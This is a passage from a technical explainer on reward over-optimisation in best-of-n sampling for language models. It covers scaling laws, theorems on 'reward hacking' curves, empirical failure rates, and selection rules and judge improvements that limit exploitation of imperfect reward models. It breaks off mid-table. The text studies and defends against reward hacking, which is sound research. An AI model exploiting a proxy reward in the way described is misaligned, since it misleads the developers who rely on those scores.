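Best-of-2,048 has a KL divergence of about 6.6 nats from the reference model, whereas one of the heavily trained models reached 250. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, but labellers judged best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally good when their average proxy rewards were the same. The worst results of training therefore probably occurred at proxy scores that best-of-n would rarely reach.

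Dubois and colleagues later saw human preference rise and then fall with best-of-n itself, and traced part of the effect to label noise.

### A law for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues measured these curves in more detail by using their "gold" reward model instead of people to score answers to general instructions. They shifted and rescaled the gold model's scores so that the reference model's answers averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

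For best-of-n, the average gold score of the selected answer closely followed a simple formula:

R = d(a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient a sets how quickly search helps at first, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Each proxy reward model has its own values of a and b.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at searches with up to 1,000 candidates, and it also did well at predicting the results of their later search with up to 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

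The formula also gives the best amount of search. Multiplying out gives R = a × d − b × d², whose slope is a − 2b × d. The slope is zero at

d = a / (2b)

where R reaches its maximum of a²/(4b). Past that point R falls, and at d = a/b it is back to zero, no better than a single sample.

For example, with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. This corresponds to about 147 candidates, using the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

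| Candidates (n) | d | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

R declines slowly past the peak because d grows slowly with n. Going from 147 candidates to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much compute and loses a third of the gain. R wouldn't return to zero until n reached about 24 million. Sixteen candidates already achieve 90% of the maximum, so with these coefficients there would be little reason to use anywhere near 147.

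With a worse reward model, where b is 0.5, R would peak at 0.5 with about 6 candidates. By 147 candidates, the search would be no better than a single sample, and at 60,000 candidates, R would be about −1.8.

In the experiments, a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and larger models had a smaller b. More training data raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried a reference model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from search because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

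The formula describes the data but doesn't explain them. Gao and colleagues found it by trying different forms, and couldn't find a satisfactory one for the proxy reward. It also can't hold for every n, because it would eventually make the gold score fall without limit. Gui and colleagues proved that if independent heavy-tailed errors were the only problem, the true reward would instead return to its average.

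Gao and colleagues suggest that a reflects the winner's curse and that b mostly reflects the extremal Goodhart effect. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly. Gao, posting as leogao, replied that simple random noise can be separated out but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

### What the gold model leaves out

In the same discussion, leogao listed three gaps between what people want and what a reward model measures. The labels may not reflect what people want, the reward model may not fit the labels, and it may do worse on outputs unlike those it was trained on. The experiments capture the second and third gaps but not the first, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct. leogao thinks it plausible that the first gap accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

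The gold and proxy models were both based on GPT-3, so they may have shared some errors. If both overrated confident-sounding answers, a search that exploited this would raise the gold score too and look successful in the experiment, but human readers might notice the problem. The size of this effect is unknown. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings. They also used only one set of tasks for the main results, although they saw visually similar curves with WebGPT.

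### At most one turning point

Nothing so far rules out a true reward that rises, falls and rises again as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that would rule it out. It has three main conditions:

1. No two outputs have the same proxy score, so every output has a definite rank.
2. The true reward is bounded, as it would be if it came from star ratings.
3. Increasing n always shifts the odds towards higher ranks. Best-of-n meets this condition. Going from 4 candidates to 16, for example, makes an output at rank 0.9 over 1,000 times more likely relative to one at rank 0.5.

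Under these conditions, according to the theorem, the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point.

This claim is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 0 in the lowest 10% of a reward model's proxy ranks, 3 in the next 40%, 2 in the next 40% and 2.5 in the top 10%. The average true reward is 2.25 with one candidate, 2.32 with two and 2.23 with four, and then it climbs towards 2.5. It therefore rises, falls and rises again, even though all three conditions hold. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about averages of a fixed curve to a curve that changes with n, the number of candidates.

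Gui and colleagues prove that the graph of true reward against n never has more turning points than the graph of true reward against proxy rank. The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues therefore holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases. In the counterexample, the true reward rises, falls and rises again as proxy rank increases, so the graph against n can have two turning points.

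The reason is easiest to see by adding one candidate at a time. A new candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current best. The search then moves up from one rank to another and gains or loses whatever true reward changes in between. The chance that it jumps over a particular rank u is

uⁿ × (1 − u)

because all n existing candidates have to be below u and the new one above it.

Now suppose the true reward rises up to rank 0.9 and falls after that. Jumps over ranks below 0.9 then bring gains, while those over higher ranks bring losses. Each extra candidate halves the chance of a jump over rank 0.5 but reduces the chance of a jump over rank 0.95 by only 5%, so the gains shrink faster than the losses. Once the losses are larger, they stay larger, and adding more candidates can't make the true reward start rising again.

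This leaves four possible shapes, which Khalaf and colleagues named.

| True reward as proxy rank increases | True reward as n increases | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Usually rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Usually falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | Falls | Immediate decline |

The word "usually" is needed because a turn from rising to falling true reward may have no visible effect if it happens at a very low rank. If the true reward rises only over the lowest-ranked few per cent of outputs and falls over the rest, even best-of-2 can be worse than a single sample.

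The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call the "inevitability of reward hacking" limits how many times the true reward can turn, but whether it turns at all depends on the reward model's errors. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't always make the true reward fall. For example, a reward model with independent normal errors belongs in the first row of the table.

### How often it happens in practice

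Gui and colleagues looked for drops in accuracy in public data covering 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five kinds of task with checkable answers, with 32 candidates per prompt. In 59 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of candidates had a higher share of correct answers than average. The other six were all in Python programming. In one of these, accuracy was highest with two candidates and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. In three others, any selection by score reduced accuracy, with drops of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

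Clear failures were therefore uncommon, but a pool of 32 can't reveal problems that would appear only with hundreds of candidates.

The result can also depend on the format of the reward model's input. In another test, Gui and colleagues used one reward model to choose among the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the input contained both the question and the answer, they found no statistically significant fall in accuracy as the number of candidates grew. When it contained only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no significant fall, so the missing question alone doesn't explain the drop. The change of format may have caused it.

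*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that the accuracy of best-of-n on the grade-school problems in GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) reports that larger searches more often choose candidates whose predicted scores are too high.

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes reward models make as searches get larger. On competition mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off after a small number of candidates, although the chance of having at least one correct candidate kept rising. Extra candidates changed the selected answer from right to wrong more often as their number grew, and more often with reward models than with a simple vote for the most common answer.

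Li and colleagues also looked at the highest-scoring wrong answer to each problem. The model had usually produced that answer fewer than five times, while common wrong answers rarely got the top score. They suggest that reward models are trained on a narrow range of answers and score unfamiliar ones inaccurately, and that a larger search turns up more unfamiliar answers. This fits the evidence, but there may also be a simpler reason. If a problem has many different rare wrong answers, one of them will often get the top score by chance.

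Making the candidates more varied had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, best-of-n became less accurate. The chance of having at least one correct candidate stayed about the same until the temperature was very high, so up to that point accuracy fell because the reward models were worse at picking out correct answers.

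## Selection rules that allow for an unreliable reward model

If extra candidates eventually make the chosen answer worse, drawing fewer can help, but the right number depends on where the reward model is wrong. The software can't detect where that is, and the right number can differ between requests. Several selection rules therefore keep the imperfect reward model and change how much a high score counts.

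Most of these rules limit how much more likely the search can make any output than it was under the reference model. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely. If the reward model greatly overrates one candidate in 200, as in the earlier example, nearly every pool of 1,024 contains an overrated one. A rule that never makes an output more than 8 times as likely returns an overrated candidate at most 4% of the time, however many candidates it draws.

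### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n outputs at random with weights proportional to exp(λ × score). The paper divides the score by λ, so its λ is the reciprocal of the one used here. If scores run from 0 to 1, the rule makes any output at most exp(λ) times as likely as it is when sampling directly from the model, which is 7.4 times for λ = 2.

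Best-of-n drifts further from the reference model as n grows. With a fixed λ, soft best-of-n instead settles down to a target distribution, in which each output's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(λ × score) and rescaled. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the target and what the rule returns shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, it stays below a chosen ε as long as

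λ ≤ log(1 + 4nε)

With ε = 0.1 nats, 16 candidates allow a λ of up to 2, and 1,000 candidates allow up to 6. The target is the best possible trade-off between the proxy reward and closeness to the reference model, so this guarantee covers only how well the search follows the proxy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) includes the gap between proxy and true reward in its analysis. Its theory and experiments both suggest that soft selection reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

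*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* compares best-of-75 with soft selection on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model controlling the arm proposed 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate scored them. Across 60 tasks with ten attempts each, the arm finished safely 43.8% of the time without search. When the faulty simulator made the arm respond too weakly, best-of-75 raised this to 48.7% and soft selection to 53.0%. When it made the arm respond too strongly, the figures were 47.8% and 52.2%. With random errors in the predicted positions of objects, they were 44.5% and 45.8%.

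The paper calls this "a modest mitigation", which may slightly overstate the effect. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The soft results quoted here come from whichever of four settings did well for that kind of error, and no single setting was best throughout. The true outcome came from an accurate simulator, not human judges.

The same experiment shows that a judge's own scores don't reveal when it is confidently wrong, a limit that also applies to reward models. The researchers tried a stricter rule that considered only movements the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. With random position errors, the number of decisions at which this rule chose an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

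### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ, instead of the two in soft best-of-n, n and λ. For each request, the software draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates, so it generates μ + 1 candidates on average.

If the software replaces scores with ranks between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson comes close to the optimal target distribution that soft best-of-n approaches. For the same average rank, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 nats higher. However, best-of-n is already very close to this optimum. With μ = 15, Best-of-Poisson has a win rate of 93.8% by the judge's own score, with a KL divergence of 1.78 nats. Best-of-15 has the same win rate at 1.77 nats.

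The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any value, whereas n must be a whole number, which is restrictive when the best n lies between 1 and 3. But Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent over-optimisation. As μ grows, the true reward can rise and then fall, as it does with best-of-n, so someone still has to choose μ well.

### HedgeTune: calibrating on true rewards

Khalaf and colleagues' answer to that problem is HedgeTune, which sets n, λ or μ using a calibration sample. The developer needs a set of outputs with both a proxy score and a true reward for each. The software converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. For best-of-n, it then looks for the n at which the average of

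true reward × (1 + n × log u) × uⁿ⁻¹

is zero. This average is the rate at which the true reward of the chosen answer changes as n increases. At n = 16, the bracket is positive for ranks above about 0.94 and negative below. Increasing n therefore helps only if the outputs at the very top are better than the ones just beneath them. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that among the outputs the rule would return, rank and true reward no longer go together.

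HedgeTune relies on the true reward having at most one turning point, which isn't always the case. The rate of change is also zero at a low point, so it would be safer to calculate the whole curve from the same calibration sample and take its maximum.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the approach on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, where they made it fall as the proxy rose. When only the top 5% of summaries were altered this way, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates.

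In a more realistic test, a larger reward model stood in for the human judges and labelled between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on these labels, in some cases after flipping 25% of them. They then searched among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where best-of-n over-optimised, they could find a value of n, λ or μ that stopped at the peak of the true reward. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy's scores. The larger model was trained on human preferences, but no person graded the results.

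Calibration would take many hours if people supplied the true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a prompted language model, or from a reward model too costly to run on every request. If people instead compared each calibration output with another random output, a win could count as 1 and a loss as 0. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take 83 hours. Few of the outputs would rank as high as those that best-of-64 returns, so for n = 64 the 10,000 comparisons would give only about as much information as 310 comparisons of real best-of-64 answers, which would take less than three hours. However, HedgeTune's sample also covers every smaller n, and people would waste less time if they graded mainly high-ranking outputs.

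Developers could also try several settings and have people compare each one's answers with ordinary outputs. Detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two win rates takes roughly 770 comparisons per setting, so trying five settings would take about 32 hours.

### InferenceTimePessimism

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose InferenceTimePessimism, a selection rule that gives extreme scores less weight than soft best-of-n does. Each extra point of score adds to a candidate's chances of being selected, rather than multiplying them as in soft best-of-n.

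1. The software generates N candidates and scores them.
2. It finds a cutoff such that the average of max(score − cutoff, 0) over all candidates equals β. The developer chooses β, and a larger β makes the rule more cautious.
3. It goes through the candidates one at a time. It accepts each with a probability of (score − cutoff) / (highest possible score − cutoff), rejects any below the cutoff, and returns the first one it accepts.

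For example, suppose the highest possible score is 1 and a large pool contains equal numbers of letters that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. With β = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.3. The software has a 0.6/0.7, or 86%, chance of accepting a letter that scores 0.9. Half of the letters it returns score 0.9, a third score 0.7 and a sixth score 0.5. With β = 0.15, the cutoff rises to 0.5, and two thirds of the returned letters score 0.9.

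This procedure is called rejection sampling. Extra candidates make the software more likely to accept one, but they don't make the rule greedier. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β, the average true reward never falls below a certain level, however large N becomes. If it starts above that level, it can still decline as N grows.

The rule doesn't need true rewards while it runs, but the ideal β depends on the reward model's average squared error, which can't be calculated from comparisons between answers alone. In practice, a developer would have to try several values of β and have people compare the results.

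### A random choice from the top

Sriraman and Block arrive at a simpler rule. They measure how far a search departs from the reference model by its E_M-divergence, the total probability the search gives outputs in excess of M times what the reference model gives them. For best-of-16 and M = 4, it is about 0.42, so about 42% of the search's probability is above four times what the reference model gives.

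They then look for the distribution with the highest average score after a penalty for this excess. It is the reference model restricted to the top 1/M of its outputs by score. The software approximates this by drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the best N/M. With 64 candidates and M = 16, it picks one of the top four. Its win rate by the judge's own score is at least 1 − 1/(2M) − 1/N, or 95.3% in this example.

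This is easier to implement than rejection sampling, and it uses only the order of the scores, so the reward model's scale doesn't matter. M still needs tuning, which takes as many human comparisons as tuning β.

### The rules compared on one example

The table gives calculated results for these rules on the earlier pool, in which half the letters are good but bad letters receive most of the highest scores because their scores vary more. The last three rows are for a very large pool, with each rule close to its best setting.

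| Rule | Chance that the chosen letter is good |
|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 64% |
| Best-of-256 | 36% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.8 | 60% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, cutoff of 0.5 | 65% |
| Random choice from the top quarter | 66% |

None of the cautious rules does much better than best-of-4, which needs only four candidates, but their results hold up when more candidates are added. With a poor setting, however, adding candidates still makes the results worse. Soft best-of-n with λ = 2 returns a good letter 38% of the time, and a random choice from the top 1/64 does so 46% of the time.

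Cautious selection also gives worse results when the judge is good. Suppose a perfect judge ranks letters whose quality follows a normal distribution. A random choice from the top quarter is on average 1.27 standard deviations better than a single sample, no matter how many candidates there are, while the best of 64 is 2.34 standard deviations better.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid this drawback by setting the degree of caution for each request according to how the candidates' scores are spread near the maximum. In their model, scores run from 0 to 1, and the share of candidates within a distance u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.5, only one candidate in 10,000 scores within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 4, nearly a third do. Their software estimates κ from the scores, then behaves more like best-of-n when κ is small and more like InferenceTimePessimism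 when it is large.

Hsu and colleagues report improvements over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and evaluations of human preference. The method can estimate κ without true rewards, but κ describes the scores, not their errors. If many candidates score near the maximum, the reward model might be overrating many of them, or the generating model might be answering the request well.

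### Ensembles and "caution"

Other methods lower the score itself where the reward model is likely to be wrong. An early version used an ensemble, which is several reward models trained separately for the same purpose. If they disagree about a candidate, at least some are wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

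With best-of-n, all three methods improved final performance by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Simple averaging still led to over-optimisation with the noisy labels, while the other two methods did not. A gold reward model supplied the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The reward models in an ensemble can all be trained on the same human labels, so no extra labeling is needed, but training and running several models multiplies the computation. The models can also make the same mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites later work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

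*From Curiosity to Caution* offers a cheaper warning signal that needs only one reward model. As a reward model reads an answer, it builds up an internal representation, which is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a small second network, the predictor, to guess this representation for ordinary answers. The predictor should then guess badly when an answer is unlike those it has seen. The software subtracts the squared error of the guess from the score:

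cautious score = score − λ × (prediction error)²

The method then returns the candidate with the highest cautious score. The researchers call this penalty "caution" because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning system for exploring situations it predicts badly.

A larger predictor estimated the representations more accurately but led to worse selection, apparently because it could also estimate the representations of unusual answers. Training the predictor to imitate a random network instead of the reward model lowered the best final accuracy from 81.0% to 74.9%.

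The main test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with up to 512 candidates per problem. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The researchers trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

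| Test | Best-of-n at its best n | Best-of-512 | Penalty alone, 512 candidates | Score and penalty, 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution beat best-of-512 by nearly 10 percentage points, but it beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n by less than 2. The penalty alone reached 80.3%, so most of the gain came from choosing the answer that looked most typical, without using the reward model's score. On the other two tests, adding the score to the penalty made the results worse.

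An example in the paper suggests why. When asked about the weight of several people's laundry, the model wrote a long step-by-step solution that ended with a wrong answer and ignored the required format. The reward model ranked it first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On these problems, typical answers follow the format and are often right.

It is much less clear that a typical letter of condolence is a good one. A penalty for unusual outputs would remove strange letters, but it might also remove the most thoughtful ones. The researchers expect caution to carry over to safety and alignment, though they tested it only on problems with right answers. Developers can train the predictor on prompts and the model's own answers, without labels. They would need people only to help choose λ, and values of 0.6 and 0.8 worked almost equally well on GSM8K.

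### A loss that no selection rule can avoid

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on what any such rule can achieve. The limit depends on the reward model's accuracy and on how often the reference model writes the kind of answer the search is meant to return.

They measure accuracy by the mean squared error, which is the average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over the reference model's ordinary outputs. For the second quantity, they imagine an ideal writer to compare the search with. For each output of the ideal writer, they calculate how many times more likely the ideal writer is to produce it than the reference model. The average of this ratio over the ideal writer's outputs is the coverage:

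coverage = average of (ideal probability / reference probability)

Suppose the reference model writes an excellent letter one time in 16, and the ideal writer produces only these excellent letters, in the same proportions as the model does. The ideal writer is then 16 times as likely as the model to produce any given excellent letter, so the coverage is 16, where a higher number is worse despite the name.

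For any selection rule and any coverage of at least 16, Huang and colleagues show that there is a case in which the rule's average true reward falls short of the ideal writer's by at least

¼ × √(coverage × mean squared error)

If the coverage is 16 and the mean squared error is 0.01, the square root of their product is 0.4 and the loss is at least 0.1, which is a tenth of the range on a scale from 0 to 1.

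A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 if the errors are spread evenly. The number 0.4 is the typical error if they all fall on one sixteenth of the outputs, because the mean squared error for those outputs is then 0.16. If those outputs are the excellent letters, the reward model could score them as ordinary, and no rule based only on the scores could determine which letters to prefer.

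The limit holds for any number of candidates. Lowering it requires a more accurate judge or a reference model that writes excellent letters more often. However, the limit describes the worst case, in which the judge's errors fall on the best outputs. Real errors may fall elsewhere, and then a search can do much better.

InferenceTimePessimism reaches the limit up to a constant factor. In the example, its ideal β would be √(0.01/16), or 0.025. The number of candidates it needs is roughly 1/β, which is 40 here, times a constant and a logarithmic factor.

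### Is best-of-n good enough?

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can miss this limit even with the best possible n. A larger n makes it easier to find rare good answers, but it also makes an overrated answer up to n times as likely, which can add up to about √(n × mean squared error) to the loss. In their worst case, the loss with a well-chosen n shrinks only in proportion to the typical error raised to the power of two thirds. Ignoring constants, a typical error of 0.001 would mean a loss of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for InferenceTimePessimism.

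Sriraman and Block's proof that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal seems to contradict this, but the two results start from different assumptions. Adam Block is an author of both papers, and the second describes the results as "not a formal contradiction".

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against the reference model |
| Reward model's error | Mean squared error of its scores | Share of random pairs it puts in the wrong order |
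| Distance from the ideal writer | Coverage | E_M-divergence |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall short of the limit | Optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with a very large n | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

The choice between maximizing win rate and maximizing average true reward matters most when a few outputs are far better or worse than the rest. Suppose almost all letters have a true reward between 0.50 and 0.51, while one in 1,000 is a masterpiece with a reward of 1. A search that always returns an ordinary letter with a reward of 0.51 beats a random letter about 99.9% of the time. Its win rate can hardly improve, but its average true reward is 0.49 lower than that of a search that always returns a masterpiece.

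The size of the reward model's error also depends on how it is measured. If the model scores the masterpieces as average letters, it puts only about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order. But the mean squared error multiplied by the coverage of 1,000 is about 0.25, and the square root of that product is 0.5, half the scale. No rule could find the masterpieces in this example, so it doesn't show that best-of-n is worse than its rivals, but it does show why the proofs reach different conclusions. According to Sriraman and Block, earlier proofs against best-of-n rely on rare outputs with very large rewards, which hardly affect the win rate.

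Both results therefore hold. Sriraman and Block argue that best-of-n looks weak only because of the earlier assumptions, since people supply comparisons rather than numerical rewards. This argument is good when the aim is for readers to prefer the answer, but less convincing when a few answers could be disastrous, because a win rate counts a disaster as a single lost comparison. The choice of remedy also depends on whether the goal is a high win rate or a high average true reward. Sriraman and Block prove that InferenceTimePessimism's target distribution can have an arbitrarily worse win rate than a random choice from the top answers. They also show that a reward model can order nearly every pair correctly and still lead to a large loss of average true reward.

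Neither guarantee is very informative for reward models of ordinary accuracy. Sriraman and Block's upper limit on how far the win rate can fall includes n times the share of pairs in the wrong order, multiplied by a logarithm. If a reward model gets 25% of pairs wrong, n × 0.25 reaches 1 with four candidates, and a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The theorem explains how best-of-n behaves with a very accurate judge, but it can't be used to determine whether 16 candidates are too many for a typical one.

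Experiments haven't settled the matter either. Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-8,192, using several language models and four reward models. The table gives Mistral-7B's relative change in accuracy on GSM8K compared with a single sample, with standard errors of about 2 percentage points.

| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% |
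| GEMMA-RM | +25% | +22% |
| LLAMA-RM | +57% | +58% |
| ARMO-RM | +53% | +64% |

With the weakest reward model, InferenceTimePessimism turned a loss into a small gain, but with ARMO-RM it lost part of the benefit of search. The comparison with best-of-n also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers used the best β they found but did not try to choose a good n. They report that the two methods performed similarly when n was well chosen.

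Their own theory predicts this. The true reward in these tests was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an ideal writer gains nothing by preferring one correct answer to another. Well-tuned best-of-n is also nearly optimal in that case under Huang and colleagues' analysis. Average reward and win rate are equivalent measures there too, so tests like these can't show which paper's assumptions suit human judgment better. That would take open-ended answers of widely varying quality. Huang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on 128 open-ended requests, but they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge rather than people.

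## Improving the judge: more compute and new human labels

A selection rule can only use the information in the scores, so at some point a search needs a better judge. Developers can improve the judge by using more computation for each verdict or by collecting new human labels. Both take effort that could instead go toward drawing more candidates.

### More candidates or better verdicts?

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out when a better judge is worth more than a larger pool. In the simplest case, the judge accepts or rejects each candidate, and the software returns one of the accepted candidates at random. Let a be the chance that a candidate is both good and accepted, and s the chance that the judge accepts it at all. The chance of returning a good candidate is then

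(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are good, which doesn't depend on n. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as n grows. The product therefore can't exceed the first factor, however large n is.

Suppose one in ten condolence letters is good, and each judge accepts 80% of the good ones. The table gives the chance of returning a good letter for three judges that differ in how many bad letters they accept.

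| Candidates (n) | Accepts 10% of bad letters | Accepts 2% | Accepts none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| 16 | 45% | 66% | 74% |
| 64 | 47% | 82% | 99.5% |

With four candidates, a better judge hardly helps, because most sets of four contain no good letter. With 16, cutting the share of bad letters the judge accepts from 10% to 2% adds 21 percentage points, while quadrupling the number of candidates adds only 2.

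Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates these quantities from a small labelled sample and then divides the budget between candidates and verdicts. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. An answer key could supply the labels because the tasks were mathematics, science questions and programming, but for letters people would have to supply them.

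A similar trade-off applies when the judge gives scores. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) models the true and proxy rewards as normally distributed, and the gain from search is the gain with a perfect judge multiplied by the correlation between the two rewards. With a correlation of 0.71, a search needs about 100 candidates to match a perfect judge choosing among 16. This formula can overestimate the gain. In a simulation where search could exploit the judge's errors, a judge with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect judge's gain with 4,096 candidates.

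### What repeated verdicts can fix

A language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score can reach a different verdict each time, so the software can ask it repeatedly and average the scores. Part of each error is random and changes from one verdict to the next. The rest is a bias that all the verdicts share, such as overrating long letters. If the random parts are independent, the average of k verdicts has an error variance of

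shared variance + (random variance / k)

Suppose the true reward, the shared error and the random error are normally distributed, with variances of 1, 1 and 3. The table shows different ways to use 64 verdicts.

| Candidates | Verdicts on each | Error variance | True reward of the chosen letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.38 | 0.92 |
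| 4 | 16 | 1.19 | 0.70 |

The best division is two verdicts on each of 32 letters, but one or four verdicts per letter do almost as well. Unlimited verdicts on 16 letters would raise the true reward to 1.25, while a perfect judge would raise it to 1.77. Averaging cannot close that gap, because it comes from the shared error.

When two options give similar results, the compute needed to write the candidates can decide between them. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts N × (1 + M) long generations for writing N candidates and giving each one M reasoned verdicts. Sixteen letters with four verdicts each take 80 generations, while 64 letters with one verdict each take 128 for about the same result. An ordinary reward model needs only one quick pass per letter, but it gives the same letter the same score every time, so repeating it adds nothing.

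Improving a judge's verdicts can be more efficient than repeating them. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on mathematics problems. The version trained on checks written by a stronger model needed up to 16 times less computation to match the version that was only prompted.

Another approach is to ask several different models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The errors of any two models had an average correlation φ of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

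k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For the nine models this is 2.18, and adding more models like them could never raise it above about 2.6. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. The majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time.

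*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, reports a similar figure of 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34). The panel still beat each of its members, so a panel can be useful even if it is worth far fewer votes than it has members.

Voting can also make a judge worse. If a judge accepts a particular bad letter 70% of the time, the majority of five verdicts accepts it 84% of the time. Iyengar proves that when there are many candidates, voting lowers the share of accepted candidates that are good if it raises the acceptance rate of bad candidates by a larger factor than that of good ones.

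For example, suppose half of all letters are good, and the judge accepts each good letter 90% of the time. Half of the bad letters are each accepted 70% of the time, and the rest are always rejected. With one verdict per letter, 72% of accepted letters are good. With the majority of five verdicts, 70% are. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. They didn't meet it on the science questions in GPQA.

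### DeepSeek's generative reward model

Repeated verdicts are more useful if the judge considers a request from different angles. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained to do this.

1. The judge reads the request and the candidates, and writes principles for judging them. For a letter of condolence, these might include warmth and tact.
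2. It writes a critique of the candidates based on those principles and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
3. The software repeats this up to 32 times with the candidates in a different order, and adds up each candidate's scores.
4. In a filtered version, a second model rates the verdicts themselves, and only the better-rated half count. Its training data consisted of earlier verdicts marked as right or wrong.

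Adding the scores also reduces ties, since 32 scores from 1 to 10 can produce any total from 32 to 320. The researchers trained the judge with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 when it gave the highest score to the response labelled best and −1 when it didn't.

The table gives the average result on four sets of tests for reward models.

| Verdicts | All count | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
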